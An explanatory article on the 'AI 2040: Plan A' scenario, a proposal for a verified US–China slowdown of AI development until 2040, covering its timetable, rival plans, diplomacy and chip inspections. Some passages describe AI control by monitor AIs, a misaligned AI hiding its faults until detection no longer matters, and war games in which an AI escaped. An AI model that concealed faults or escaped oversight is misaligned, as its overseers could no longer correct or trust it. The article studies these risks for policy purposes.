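# AI 2040: Plan A and its path of slowed AI development to 2040

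## What Plan A proposes and how long the slowdown lasts

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a policy proposal written as a story about the future. The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that forecasts AI development, released it on 9 July 2026. In the story, the United States and China agree to slow the development of the most advanced AI, and each can check that the other is complying. AI that surpasses people at nearly everything arrives in 2040 rather than 2030. The main text covers the years from 2027 onwards, and more than a dozen supplements give details on topics such as hidden chips, economic growth and data centre inspections.

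Six people signed Plan A: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Press coverage tends to lead with Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the organisation. But according to the credits, as Hamamoto (2026) points out in *What Is AI 2040?*, Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content, while Kokotajlo supplied much of the underlying thinking and drafted a good part of the story. The blogger Scott Alexander also wrote some passages but chose not to sign. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, is the easiest place to start, though the opinions in it are Alexander's own.

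Four of the six had already worked with Alexander on *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast of how AIs might take over AI research in 2027 and how a race between the United States and China might follow. *AI 2027* has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", and states that neither is a recommendation. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A common complaint was that the forecast offered no course of action, and *Plan A* is the same group's response.

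### The terms and the fear behind the plan

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. AI 2040: Plan A predicts that it will come through an intelligence explosion, in which AIs become able to do AI research, each generation helps build a better one, and progress becomes very rapid. This research requires compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train AIs and run them for customers. The plan gives compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

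Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct what its developers intend, while control means using safeguards to keep an AI from doing serious harm even if its goals are wrong. For example, an AI might run in a sealed data centre where other AIs watch everything it does and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, expects control to work, with enough care, on AIs about as capable as the best human experts, but not on a superintelligence. So the plan relies on control up to the level of top experts, stops there, and goes further only once alignment is much better than it is today.

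*AI 2040: Plan A* considers it more likely than not that people will lose control of their AIs if nobody slows down. It also warns that even if alignment turned out to be easy, a handful of people (possibly one) would for some months control the only superintelligences, and some of their options would amount to taking over the world. Kokotajlo added three problems in an interview on 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*: war between the great powers, mass unemployment, and misuse of AI by weak actors, above all to make biological weapons. The plan includes more than a slower timetable because delay alone would do little about several of these problems. For example, if a single government project spent ten careful years developing superintelligence, one government would still control it.

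### Testing a policy by writing out its success

*AI 2040: Plan A* is written as a story to apply a method called scenario scrutiny, which means trying to write a detailed, plausible future in which a policy succeeds. According to *AI 2040: Plan A*, anyone who tries this with most AI proposals soon gets stuck or has to include side effects that the proposal's supporters never mentioned. Few people try it, on this account, because scrutinizing their own policy reveals embarrassing problems, and scrutinizing a rival's is a lot of work for little rhetorical gain. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026), published the day after the release, invited others to write competing scenarios and noted that nobody had publicly worked through any rival proposal in nearly as much depth.

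AI 2040: Plan A tries to keep its recommendations separate from its predictions. It recommends that governments carry out the plan, which its authors think is unlikely to happen, and predicts what would follow if they did. The American offer of a deal in 2029 is therefore a recommendation, while the very fast economic growth of the early 2030s is a forecast that assumes the United States follows it. Alexander explains that the American government makes good decisions by assumption, while other governments have to behave believably, which includes cheating when they would benefit from it.

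This distinction is clearer in principle than in the text. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts, complained that readers cannot easily tell which parts are aims and which are meant to be realistic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports that many others had the same trouble. Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the two. Some of the difficulty seems unavoidable, though, because the scenario requires the United States to keep making sensible choices for eleven years after 2029, through mass unemployment and several elections. Each prediction about the later 2030s therefore depends on a growing number of recommended choices.

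A story in which Plan A succeeds shows that the plan's parts fit together along one path, but not whether they would on other paths. A reader commenting under the AI Futures Project's launch post suggested that a frightened American government might simply take over the AI companies. (One of the four sketched alternatives does merge the big laboratories under the president, but Plan A leaves them in private hands.) Still, Plan A gives so many dates and quantities that critics can challenge specific claims, which they can't do with the vaguer proposals Larsen had in mind.

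### Four principles and a timetable

The plan rests on four principles.

- Buy time: governments forbid an intelligence explosion, so that AI improves year by year at something like its historical pace.
- Publish research: developers make public nearly everything about how they train AIs, while what customers do with those AIs stays private.
- Spread AI widely: dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so that no single project gets far ahead.
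- Keep progress reversible: if the deal collapses, the two sides can destroy the data centres built under it, which puts everyone roughly back where they started.

The four principles are connected. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the wide spread of AI follows from the two principles before it, because laggards catch up by themselves when the leaders move slowly and publish their methods. Reversibility is meant to repair damage that the other three would cause. Chip production continues during a slowdown, so if the deal broke down after some years, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute and go correspondingly faster. A slowdown with no provision for this could leave the world worse off than no slowdown at all, which is the kind of side effect that scenario scrutiny should reveal.

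Publishing algorithms also conflicts with keeping AI progress reversible, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm once it is public. According to Hamamoto, the countries in the scenario respond by steering progress towards more computing power and away from better methods. This can only partly solve the problem, since developers will still find some better methods and the plan requires them to publish what they find.

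The table follows the scenario's yearly chapters as Hamamoto lists them, with some details from Astral Codex Ten. The capability limit is an agreed ceiling on how capable new AIs may be, which both countries raise together.

| Year | Events in the scenario | What AI capability does |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | AI agents form a second workforce; Congress passes a transparency law that changes little; AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 election | Rises at the ordinary, unrestricted pace |
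| 2029 | The United States proposes a deal and China accepts; owners of large data centres declare their chips; most of the world joins by the end of the year | New training stops; existing AIs keep running |
| 2030 | Research restarts in the open, under the four principles | Starts to rise again, slowly |
| 2031–2034 | Governments raise the capability limit in steps; economies grow at extraordinary rates | Rises gradually within the human range |
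| 2035 | AI equals or surpasses top human experts in every field | Pauses |
| 2036–2039 | People and AIs work on alignment, and people begin to trust some of the AIs | Stays at the pause |
| 2040 | Trusted AIs receive the final say over certain powers of government; regulators loosen the limits | Climbs, carefully, to superintelligence |

### Ten years or fourteen

The best single figure for the length of the delay is ten years. In the launch post for the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence comes in 2040, but would have come in 2030 without action by the American and Chinese governments. Larsen gave Axios a similar figure, "maybe a decade or so", compared with a single year at full speed.

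Fourteen years is a different quantity, the time from the scenario's publication in 2026 to its last chapter in 2040. It turns up in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, where the reader doubts that "14 years (2026-2040)" of rapid progress could go by without producing superintelligence much earlier. As a measure of the slowdown the number is too big. It takes in about three years before the deal, during which nobody in the scenario slows anything down. The deal itself covers the remaining eleven: roughly one with new training at a halt, five of gradual scaling and five at the pause. (Alexander writes of about ten years of work at the top-expert level, which does not fit a pause that starts in 2035 and ends in 2040.)

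The correction does not remove the reader's doubt, because even five years is a long time for millions of expert-level AIs to stay at the same level of capability, and they would do so only because governments enforced a limit. How far anyone could enforce that limit depends on inspections and hidden chips.

Scientists wrote Plan A, but it relies on governments to impose the slowdown, not on researchers agreeing to work more slowly. Governments decide who may receive new chips, inspect each other's data centres and set the capability limit, and each regulates the companies in its territory. Companies continue to train and sell AIs below that limit. Plan A leaves the job to governments on the expectation that no developer will slow down alone, because the leader will be too close to its rivals to do so without losing its lead.

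The news site Semafor gives a third length, writing that the plan "pauses development for a couple of years". No stage of the timetable matches this. The halt to new training in 2029 is over by the following year, and the pause at expert level lasts about five years. The same article says the pause is meant to let the industry build "scaffolding around safe development". Here "scaffolding" means what must be in place before AI can safely advance further, which in Plan A includes inspections, published research, control and a better understanding of alignment. AI developers use the same word for the software around an AI model that feeds it instructions, gives it tools such as a web browser, stores its notes and restarts it after each step. That software makes an AI more capable without new training, so a reader who took the word in this sense could think the pause was meant to make AI more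 capable.

Plan A's slowdown lasts about ten years, and the time needed for alignment research sets the lower limit. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would almost certainly be too short, partly because a capable, misaligned AI might hide its faults until being caught no longer mattered, so ordinary trial and error would miss them. Kokotajlo doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers alone. The hope is to develop trustworthy expert-level AIs partway through the slowdown and have vast numbers of them do the research.

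The deal's fragility limits how long the slowdown can safely last, according to Astral Codex Ten. Arms-control treaties tend to decay, and a secret project on hidden chips, though slow, might reach a dangerous level after somewhat more than ten years. As chips and methods improve, a dangerous AI also needs less hardware, until inspectors can no longer hope to find it all. The plan still lets the pause continue past 2040 for as long as alignment remains unsolved. Alexander says the quick step from handover to superintelligence is there "just for narrative flow", and that he would give the trusted AIs until 2100 if they asked for it.

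The ten-year figure depends on when superintelligence would arrive without a slowdown, and that forecast has moved earlier since July. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By then, roughly, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI. If superintelligence would follow within a year or so, as in *AI 2027*, then holding it off until 2040 means a delay of about twelve or thirteen years. The bigger problem is that a deal struck in 2029 would come after the intelligence explosion it was supposed to prevent.

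The group has changed its advice to match. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a reply on 1 December to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, Lifland (2026) still holds that very low risk requires "many years of slowdown" and probably an international agreement. But Lifland no longer wants to wait for the agreement, and argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate.

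## Getting to a US–China deal by 2029

Plan A depends on an American president who will offer China a deal, and the first two years of the scenario lead up to that president's election. In 2027, as Kokotajlo described it to 80,000 Hours, life looks much as it did in 2026. AI agents do more and their makers earn more, but people still have to manage the agents, even in programming. In 2028 other professions change as software engineering did, and many people keep their jobs but spend more of their time directing AIs. The AI companies keep growing, workers begin to feel the effects, and AI becomes the main topic of the 2028 election. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, adds a series of scares, which he calls "Mythos moments" after an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. These convince the government that it has no control over the situation as long as the AI race continues.

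This is one of the more believable parts of the story because none of it requires a surprising breakthrough. Paul Roetzer, in SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, says it is the part Americans must not ignore. The timeline may be too slow, though. Kokotajlo expects real events to move somewhat faster, and in July he gave even odds that companies would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, a few weeks before the president who is supposed to prevent it would take office.

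### The president's five options

The AI Futures Project sketches four alternatives to Plan A and labels them B, C, D and S.

The "D" in Plan D stands for "default" or "do nothing", and it is the only option that requires no new action from anyone. The companies race through the intelligence explosion, put AIs in charge of the research, and work with the government to bring those AIs into weapons programmes and robot factories. The case for Plan D is that China may be about to do the same, and that whichever country holds back will lose.

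Under Plan C, the US keeps racing China but uses its lead to make AI safer. The government adds rules and safeguards until they have slowed American AI development by a few months, but no more, because further delay would let China win. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) defends a version of this as a backup. AI companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless rival lasts. They would pause as late as possible, so that they could study alignment with AIs on the brink of superintelligence. Alexander calls this dangerous but finds it hard to think of anything better if nobody can stop the race.

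Plan C leaves too little time for alignment. Alexander's examples are leads of six months and two months, and Kokotajlo thinks aligning a superintelligence will probably take more than a year. AI 2040: Plan A also says the leading company probably won't have much of a lead.

In Plan B, the United States slows down as in Plan C but also sabotages Chinese AI projects to make its lead last longer. A president who thinks talks are hopeless might prefer this to a two-month pause, but sabotage invites retaliation, and the Plan B scenario turns into a conflict.

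Plan S shuts down the development of new AIs, while Plan A continues it slowly, in public and under mutual inspection. AI 2040 expects large parts of the public to be demanding a shutdown by 2029. Kokotajlo concedes that Plan S might protect against a concentration of power even better than Plan A.

Kokotajlo says a government could lead with Plan B, C or D, or fall back on one of them if negotiations fail. Alexander similarly advises working for a global agreement while being ready to carry out Plan C competently if there isn't one.

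In the short scenarios for B, C and D, the two governments negotiate, but the talks fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance and China won't accept a deal it can't check. The United States has reason to be reluctant, since inspectors might steal trade or military secrets. Kokotajlo answers that the secrets are already leaking. He assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated the American AI companies, and Plan A would have them publish most of their training methods anyway. That answer is reasonable for research, but less so for data centres that do military or intelligence work. The reason for the breakdown is also invented, so the scenarios illustrate one obstacle but can't show that it is the main one. Even if a government agreed to inspections, it could still fail to agree with the other on how much computing power each side keeps.

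### Why China might accept, and why it might not

Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders currently have no reason to sign a deal, because they probably don't take loss of control very seriously and probably believe that time is on their side. He expects no deal unless they either come to fear AI itself or realise that America's advantage in chips will keep it ahead and that superintelligence is too close for a strategy that takes decades. Alexander says an enforced tie is an improvement for a country that is losing.

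Some recent evidence suggests that the fear is growing. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject from such an authoritative outlet. However, the article may express only the journal's view, and it doesn't call for slowing down. The same post gives the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence. The AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which suggests that it isn't worried about an intelligence explosion.

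The argument from weakness depends partly on American policy, because Chinese leaders can hope to catch up as long as they can hope for more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expects China's shortage of AI chips to get worse as demand grows faster than supply. But it also calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Washington has not been consistent. After the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in May 2026, according to an account from Fudan University, Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged that Trump had announced that China could buy certain chips, while a House committee was advancing a bill to restrict chipmaking equipment further.

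It is also unclear how much of a tie China would get. Both countries would train AIs up to the same capability limit, and published research would help China reach it. But Kokotajlo says that the United States keeps its lead in compute throughout the scenario, so it could run more AIs than China even once both sides' AIs are equally capable. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to slow down if the deal fixes it permanently in second place, and that Washington must therefore be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. One could reply that a smaller share of equally capable AIs is much better for China than losing the race outright, but that would persuade Beijing only if it already thinks it is losing.

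None of this justifies assuming that China will refuse. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument common around the American AI industry, that America must slow down but can't, because China would have to slow down too and won't. Thompson found that many people who make this argument begin by admitting that they are not experts on China.

Kokotajlo suspects that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because the leader in a race is tempted to think that things are fine. He offers American sceptics two reasons for a deal that don't depend on AIs turning against people. A race could end American democracy, and it could provoke a world war, because every other country would be terrified of what the winner might do. These reasons should persuade most citizens and soldiers. Kokotajlo admits that the hardest people to persuade are the president,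 who has to make the offer, and the heads of the AI companies, because they might hope to end up in control themselves.

His reply to people who find the plan unrealistic is that governments change their minds quickly under pressure. The Trump administration, for example, went from opposing all sorts of AI regulation to ordering a halt to the deployment of an Anthropic model. In the roughly 100 war games that Kokotajlo's group has run, players representing the US and China have repeatedly agreed to unplug their data centres, but usually after an AI had already escaped, which was too late. The games show that people who imagine themselves in such a crisis find a joint shutdown natural. They are weak evidence about what real governments would do, and they give no reason to expect agreement before the crisis.

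### What the deal stops in 2029

The deal first stops the training of new AIs, but existing AIs keep serving customers. Kokotajlo describes "a literal pause" of about six months in 2029 while the two countries set up their inspection system, after which development resumes at a cautious pace.

The halt can be that short and painless only because monitoring equipment has been developed in advance. In the scenario, technicians install it in existing data centres, where it allows AIs to be run for customers but prevents large training runs. Without it, Kokotajlo says, the two countries could still begin the halt immediately by sending people to each other's data centres to confirm by touch that the chips were cold and switched off. But the data centres would then stay off, earning nothing, during a crash programme of 6 to 18 months to develop the equipment. Alexander estimates that the monitoring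 technology needs one to two years of work, so somebody has to fund it in 2027 or 2028, before there is a deal. Both men want that work to start now.

Eclibra's *90 страниц против одной реплики* (2026), a Russian-language article by an AI agent, gives two terms of its own, a halt to training until the end of 2029 and a quota of 30 million H100-equivalents. The halt matches Kokotajlo's six months if it begins around the middle of 2029, and its end date fits the scenario, in which the inspection system is ready in 2030.

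The quota makes no sense as a limit on all computing power. One of Plan A's authors told a reader that the scenario's world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, roughly half of them in use for AI research. A ceiling of 30 million would mean switching off 85% of them, even though the scenario keeps existing AIs running. Eclibra itself says a single leading laboratory has 36 million. The figure may refer to something narrower, such as one year's new chips or the share available for training, but Eclibra's summary doesn't explain it, so it can't be used for calculations.

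Kokotajlo compares the deal to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, rather than to a treaty that two leaders sign once. The two governments were hostile, but they planned the war together day by day, even while the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project. Under the deal, hundreds of Chinese and American officials would be in constant contact and decide cases as they arose. This flexibility helps when nobody knows which AI will cause the next dispute, but it also makes much of the deal depend on the people running it, and a new administration could replace many of them. Other countries would have a say from the start, and over a year or two most of the major ones would join what the scenario calls the Consortium.

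### The case for shutting it all down

Many people who share the fears behind Plan A think it is too weak. They ask why anyone should keep building AI if it may well kill everyone.

AI 2040: Plan A argues against a shutdown mainly because it would not last. Alexander points to arms control. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades, until the last one lost its force over the war in Ukraine and expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. When a shutdown collapsed, the race would start again at full speed, with little progress made on alignment. Under Plan A, researchers would at least have had increasingly capable AIs to study and to help with the research during that time.

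Kokotajlo also argues that a shutdown would be more vulnerable to cheating. Under Plan A, governments can adjust the pace so that the public projects stay ahead of any covert project, whereas a shutdown halts the public projects and gives a covert one time to catch up. A shutdown would also give up the benefits of roughly human-level AIs, which he thinks would be enough to transform the economy. Still, he says he might switch to Plan S if he became convinced that a shutdown was more feasible and stable than Plan A, for instance because such deals could hold for decades.

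About two of the group's war games went the way the authors fear. The players tightly restricted compute for AI development, without monitoring how it was used. Few people could work with advanced AIs, so alignment research made little progress. A couple of years later, a new administration raced to superintelligence and lost control of it. This is a real weakness of a shutdown with no other measures, but the group has played only about ten games that start from a Plan A deal, and the players themselves chose to lift the restrictions.

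Supporters of a shutdown can reasonably reply that if the race might resume at full speed, governments should destroy the means of resuming it. A reader commenting on the scenario's launch post proposed that China and America's allies destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the factories that make them, the most advanced lithography machines (which print the circuits onto the chips) and the equipment for building those machines. They would also disperse the engineering teams so that the know-how was lost. Governments would then only have to make sure that nobody rebuilt the factories, which the reader thought much easier than policing dangerous research. The stock market would crash, but the reader doubted that the loss would be more than about twice Plan A's.

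One Plan A author replied that this was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", but was unsure. The objection was again that a country could run a covert project. Suppose one country hides 100,000 chips, and negotiations on how to restart AI safely are still unfinished in 2040. Over the decade, the hidden project has improved its algorithms by a factor of ten or a hundred and is now a few years from automating AI research. Its chips could be decisive if everyone else had given up theirs, but under Plan A they would hardly matter, because they would be only 0.05% of the 200 million chips that exist in the scenario in 2029.

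This objection is serious but not decisive. Chips wear out, and without advanced factories cheaters could not replace theirs. They would also have to find those better algorithms almost alone, with little published research to draw on. The author conceded that the answer was not obvious, and said that the group's model of covert projects could be used to study it. Until someone does that study, the claim that Plan A is better than a shutdown rests mostly on a judgement about how long governments can keep an agreement.

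A proposal from the same discussion falls between the two plans. Governments would let research on algorithms continue but heavily restrict the supply of chips, instead of building vast numbers of data centres as Plan A does. Its proponent thought that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years, and someone who replied ranked it among about five plans that can compete with the published one. Kokotajlo's reasoning gives it some support. He told 80,000 Hours that a collapse would be less dangerous if countries had built no new computing power during the deal, because building more takes time. Plan A needs a way to destroy its new chips because they would already exist if the deal collapsed.

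The most developed version of a shutdown is a draft treaty that a group of researchers published in November 2025. Like Plan A, it would begin with the United States and China and rely on verification instead of trust. Unlike Plan A, it would forbid dangerous research as well as large training runs, and it has no plan for reaching superintelligence, which would wait until people could develop it safely. The researchers acknowledge that their treaty would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up America's technological lead, risk leaking sensitive information through inspections, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and open some paths to authoritarian rule, though fewer in their view than the present course does. Plan A shares the drawbacks of inspection, but it avoids the lost benefits and the lost lead, which an American president would find hardest to defend. It does so by allowing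 millions of expert-level AIs, despite the danger.

### Regulating at home first

In the scenario, the United States goes to China first and imposes serious limits on its own companies only as part of the deal. Richard Ngo objected that domestic concerns might drive AI policy more than rivalry does. Kokotajlo largely agrees, and calls the original version "too DC-brained" because it assumes that America can't regulate AI until China does, even though a large part of the American public already wants strict rules regardless of what other countries do. He told 80,000 Hours that he wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own industry and then inviting China to match it.

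He thinks this is more plausible and a better strategy. A government that has already made sacrifices is more convincing in negotiations than one that is racing. The rules would also start working immediately, which matters if a breakthrough comes while the diplomats are still talking.

Kokotajlo's example is a cap on the computing power that companies use for research. He roughly estimates that the leading companies use half their computing power for research and training. The government would limit that share to 20% and leave 80% for customers, which would make AI services a little cheaper. Inspectors could check compliance fairly easily because they would need to know only what type of work each data centre does. The cap would cut computing power for research by 60%, and Kokotajlo guesses off the top of his head that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%.

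China would catch up, but he expects only by a little, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones through published work, leaks, probable espionage, and distillation (training an AI on another AI's answers). If that is right, slowing American research is the most effective way to slow Chinese research.

This is hard to reconcile with his account of China's motives, in which Chinese leaders want a deal once they see that they can't catch up. A voluntary American slowdown makes catching up look easier. Salib's threat of throttling would instead put pressure on China until it signs. A president could try both, limiting research at home while enforcing the controls on chips, and Kokotajlo does want Washington either to enforce its export controls or to repeal them. Half-enforced controls are bad for a deal because if smugglers have brought in chips that even the Chinese government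 can't locate, China can't prove that it is complying, even if it wants to.

Alexander's *Against SURA* attacks a similar-sounding position, "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", which holds that conscientious companies or countries must simply stop, with no plan for what happens if the others race on. Kokotajlo's cap is milder. American AI would still advance at half its present speed or better, and the invitation to China would go out at the same time, with about four weeks to negotiate. Lifland's call in December for the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible is closer to SURA, but differs in that the pause is meant to lead to negotiations. A lot would therefore depend on how long America kept to the pause if China refused.

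### Diplomacy and law at the end of 2026

The two governments have begun to talk. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted in September that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' next meeting. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Trump said that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs points out that the Chinese record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Unspecified guardrails fall far short of allowing Chinese inspectors into American data centres, but they are a decent start two years before the scenario's deal.

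Six countries and ten companies signed a declaration on AI safety on 9 November, but the United States and China did not, The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and set no common limits on risk, so the declaration would not have slowed AI development even if both countries had signed.

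Washington's main step at home is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump in September. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The accord doesn't limit training, but auditors could become useful if a later law gave them rules to enforce.

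The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, is the closest thing to Kokotajlo's first step. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The bill has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it early in 2027, those measures would start in the second half of 2028, after the date by which Kokotajlo's group now expects a superhuman AI researcher.

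The two countries are moving apart on chips and technology. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, describes an American rule that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule closes a route by which Chinese laboratories used Nvidia chips abroad without importing them, and took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. If it works, it could do more than any summit to persuade Beijing that it can't catch up, but it could also convince Beijing that Washington wants to win the race rather than end it.

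China had proposed its own export controls in October, as AsiaOne (2026) reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. They would cover 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would exempt whatever is already public and simplify licensing for open-source releases. Under Plan A, China's developers would have to publish nearly everything about how they train their AIs, which may include know-how that the draft would require a licence to export.

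## Finding the chips and checking how they are used

A deal between the United States and China has to hold up even if both are trying to cheat, since neither will take the other's word. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, divides the problem into three jobs for the two countries: taking joint control of newly made chips, finding existing ones, and putting nearly all of them in data centres that both sides can inspect. Two supplements to the scenario, *Verification Plan* and *Covert AI Projects*, cover how inspectors would check those data centres and what a government could still hide.

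### Counting the chips

New chips are relatively easy to track because few companies design AI chips, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and few can manufacture them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. The two governments would tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and would send inspectors to the factories to check that every chip goes where it should. Alexander says that export controls already work a bit like this, and that the deal would tighten them and let China take part in the auditing. China's part would be a big change, since its officials would be checking Nvidia's sales and, more awkwardly, working inside factories in Taiwan.

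Most existing chips are easy to find because they sit in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres owned by big companies, so nobody would have to search people's laptops or small firms' servers. Inspectors would trace the remaining chips through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and others. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects these methods to locate 98.5% of existing chips.

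Sales records are a poor guide to smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Many of these chips are presumably in ordinary commercial data centres, which China could declare. But an American inspector who relied on Nvidia's records would start out missing about a third of China's stock, far more than 1.5%.

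Chips that report their own location would help. Nvidia has a tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence, and wants companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to verify where the chips are. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia has given no start date, and that the research centre CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to show that a chip is in the wrong country, but someone would still have to check in person whether it is in a licensed data centre or a tunnel ten miles away.

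### Licensed sites and the devices inside them

Once the two countries have found the chips, they move them to licensed data centres, which Alexander calls "whitesites". Each side may send auditors to the other's sites to check that the monitoring equipment is installed and that nobody has tampered with it. Their colleagues in the chip factories confirm that new chips also go to licensed sites.

If auditors came once a month, Kokotajlo points out, a company could do as it liked until the next visit. Devices that record everything a data centre does would solve this problem. Auditors might also not recognise what they saw, for example if a company disguised dangerous training as harmless alignment research. Spotting this takes experts, and at sites used for training, Plan A supplies them by publishing the activity for anyone to examine.

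Sites that serve customers are harder to check because their activity stays private. Inspectors have to establish that a data centre is running only approved AIs, without reading what people ask them. Running an AI to answer customers' requests is called inference. Unlike training, it doesn't change the AI's weights, the numbers that determine how the AI behaves. So if a site claims to be doing only inference, an inspector can rerun a recorded request on the approved AI and see whether the same answer comes out.

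*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how this could work between hostile parties:

1. Taps on the network cables record the data that passes between the machines.
2. The operator keeps the readable record. The inspector gets only a commitment to it, a sort of digital seal that would reveal any later change.
3. Some time afterwards, the inspector picks part of the record at random and demands to check it.
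4. The operator enters that part into a sealed computer system, which reruns the work and gives the inspector an answer in a format agreed in advance, and nothing else.

The operator can't tell which part of the record the inspector will pick, so a fairly small number of checks can catch secret training. Suppose that 1% of a site's recorded work is secret training. If each check is reliable, 500 random checks would miss all of it less than 1% of the time. The inspector must also be sure that the record is complete, because if a tenth of the chips could work without leaving any trace in it, the operator would do the training on those chips.

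Each government will suspect that the other has rigged the equipment. The design therefore has both sides repeat the same computations and compare results, and the only parts both must trust are simple analog components that either can take apart and inspect. Lawfare describes the cryptographic idea behind this sort of check, in which one party runs an agreed program on its private data and the other can confirm that the right program ran on the right data while seeing only the result. A Chinese inspector could thus confirm that an American data centre had run only approved AIs without learning anything about its customers.

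The line between serving and training isn't always clear, however. Much of modern training consists of having an AI attempt tasks and then grading the attempts, and the attempts look just like inference. A secret project could also pose as a customer of an operator that honestly sells access to an approved AI, then train its own AI on the answers. Larsen lists better ways to limit the gains from this kind of copying among the open problems. The obvious remedy is to watch for customers who ask suspicious questions in bulk, but that reduces the privacy that the rest of the system is designed to protect.

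According to 80,000 Hours, the first round of hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion centre. If these figures are even roughly right, no government or company could credibly claim that it can't afford verification. Time is the tighter constraint, because Alexander estimates that the equipment is still one to two years away.

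### The laboratory under the dam

Plan A accepts that inspectors will miss some chips. Kokotajlo says a covert state-run project was one of the main concerns behind the plan from the start. He told 80,000 Hours that the group worked through an example in which the Chinese Communist Party builds one underneath a hydroelectric power station. They worked out how much power the site would need, how smuggled chips would get there, and how fast the AI research would go. A dam is a sensible choice because it would be hard to take enough power from the public grid without anyone noticing, even with newer chips that need less power for the same work. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 1.5 million of them would need about a gigawatt before cooling, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

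The size of the project depends on whether the 1.5% is a share of the world's chips or of China's. If it is a share of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents, it comes to 3 million. But Alexander at one point describes it as 1.5% of China's own chips, which would be 300,000 if, for example, China had a tenth of the world's total.

The supplement on covert projects, which a reader quoted under Larsen's post, gives a more careful estimate. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. That is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 1.5 million. The 3 million implied by Alexander's figure is about twice the median, so it is a bad case. The estimate also assumes that the United States carries out its side competently,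 which the plan recommends but which is far from certain.

The only available figure for a leading laboratory's chip stock is Eclibra's 36 million, which is weakly sourced but believable given the scenario's total. A covert project of median size has one twenty-fourth as many chips as that laboratory.

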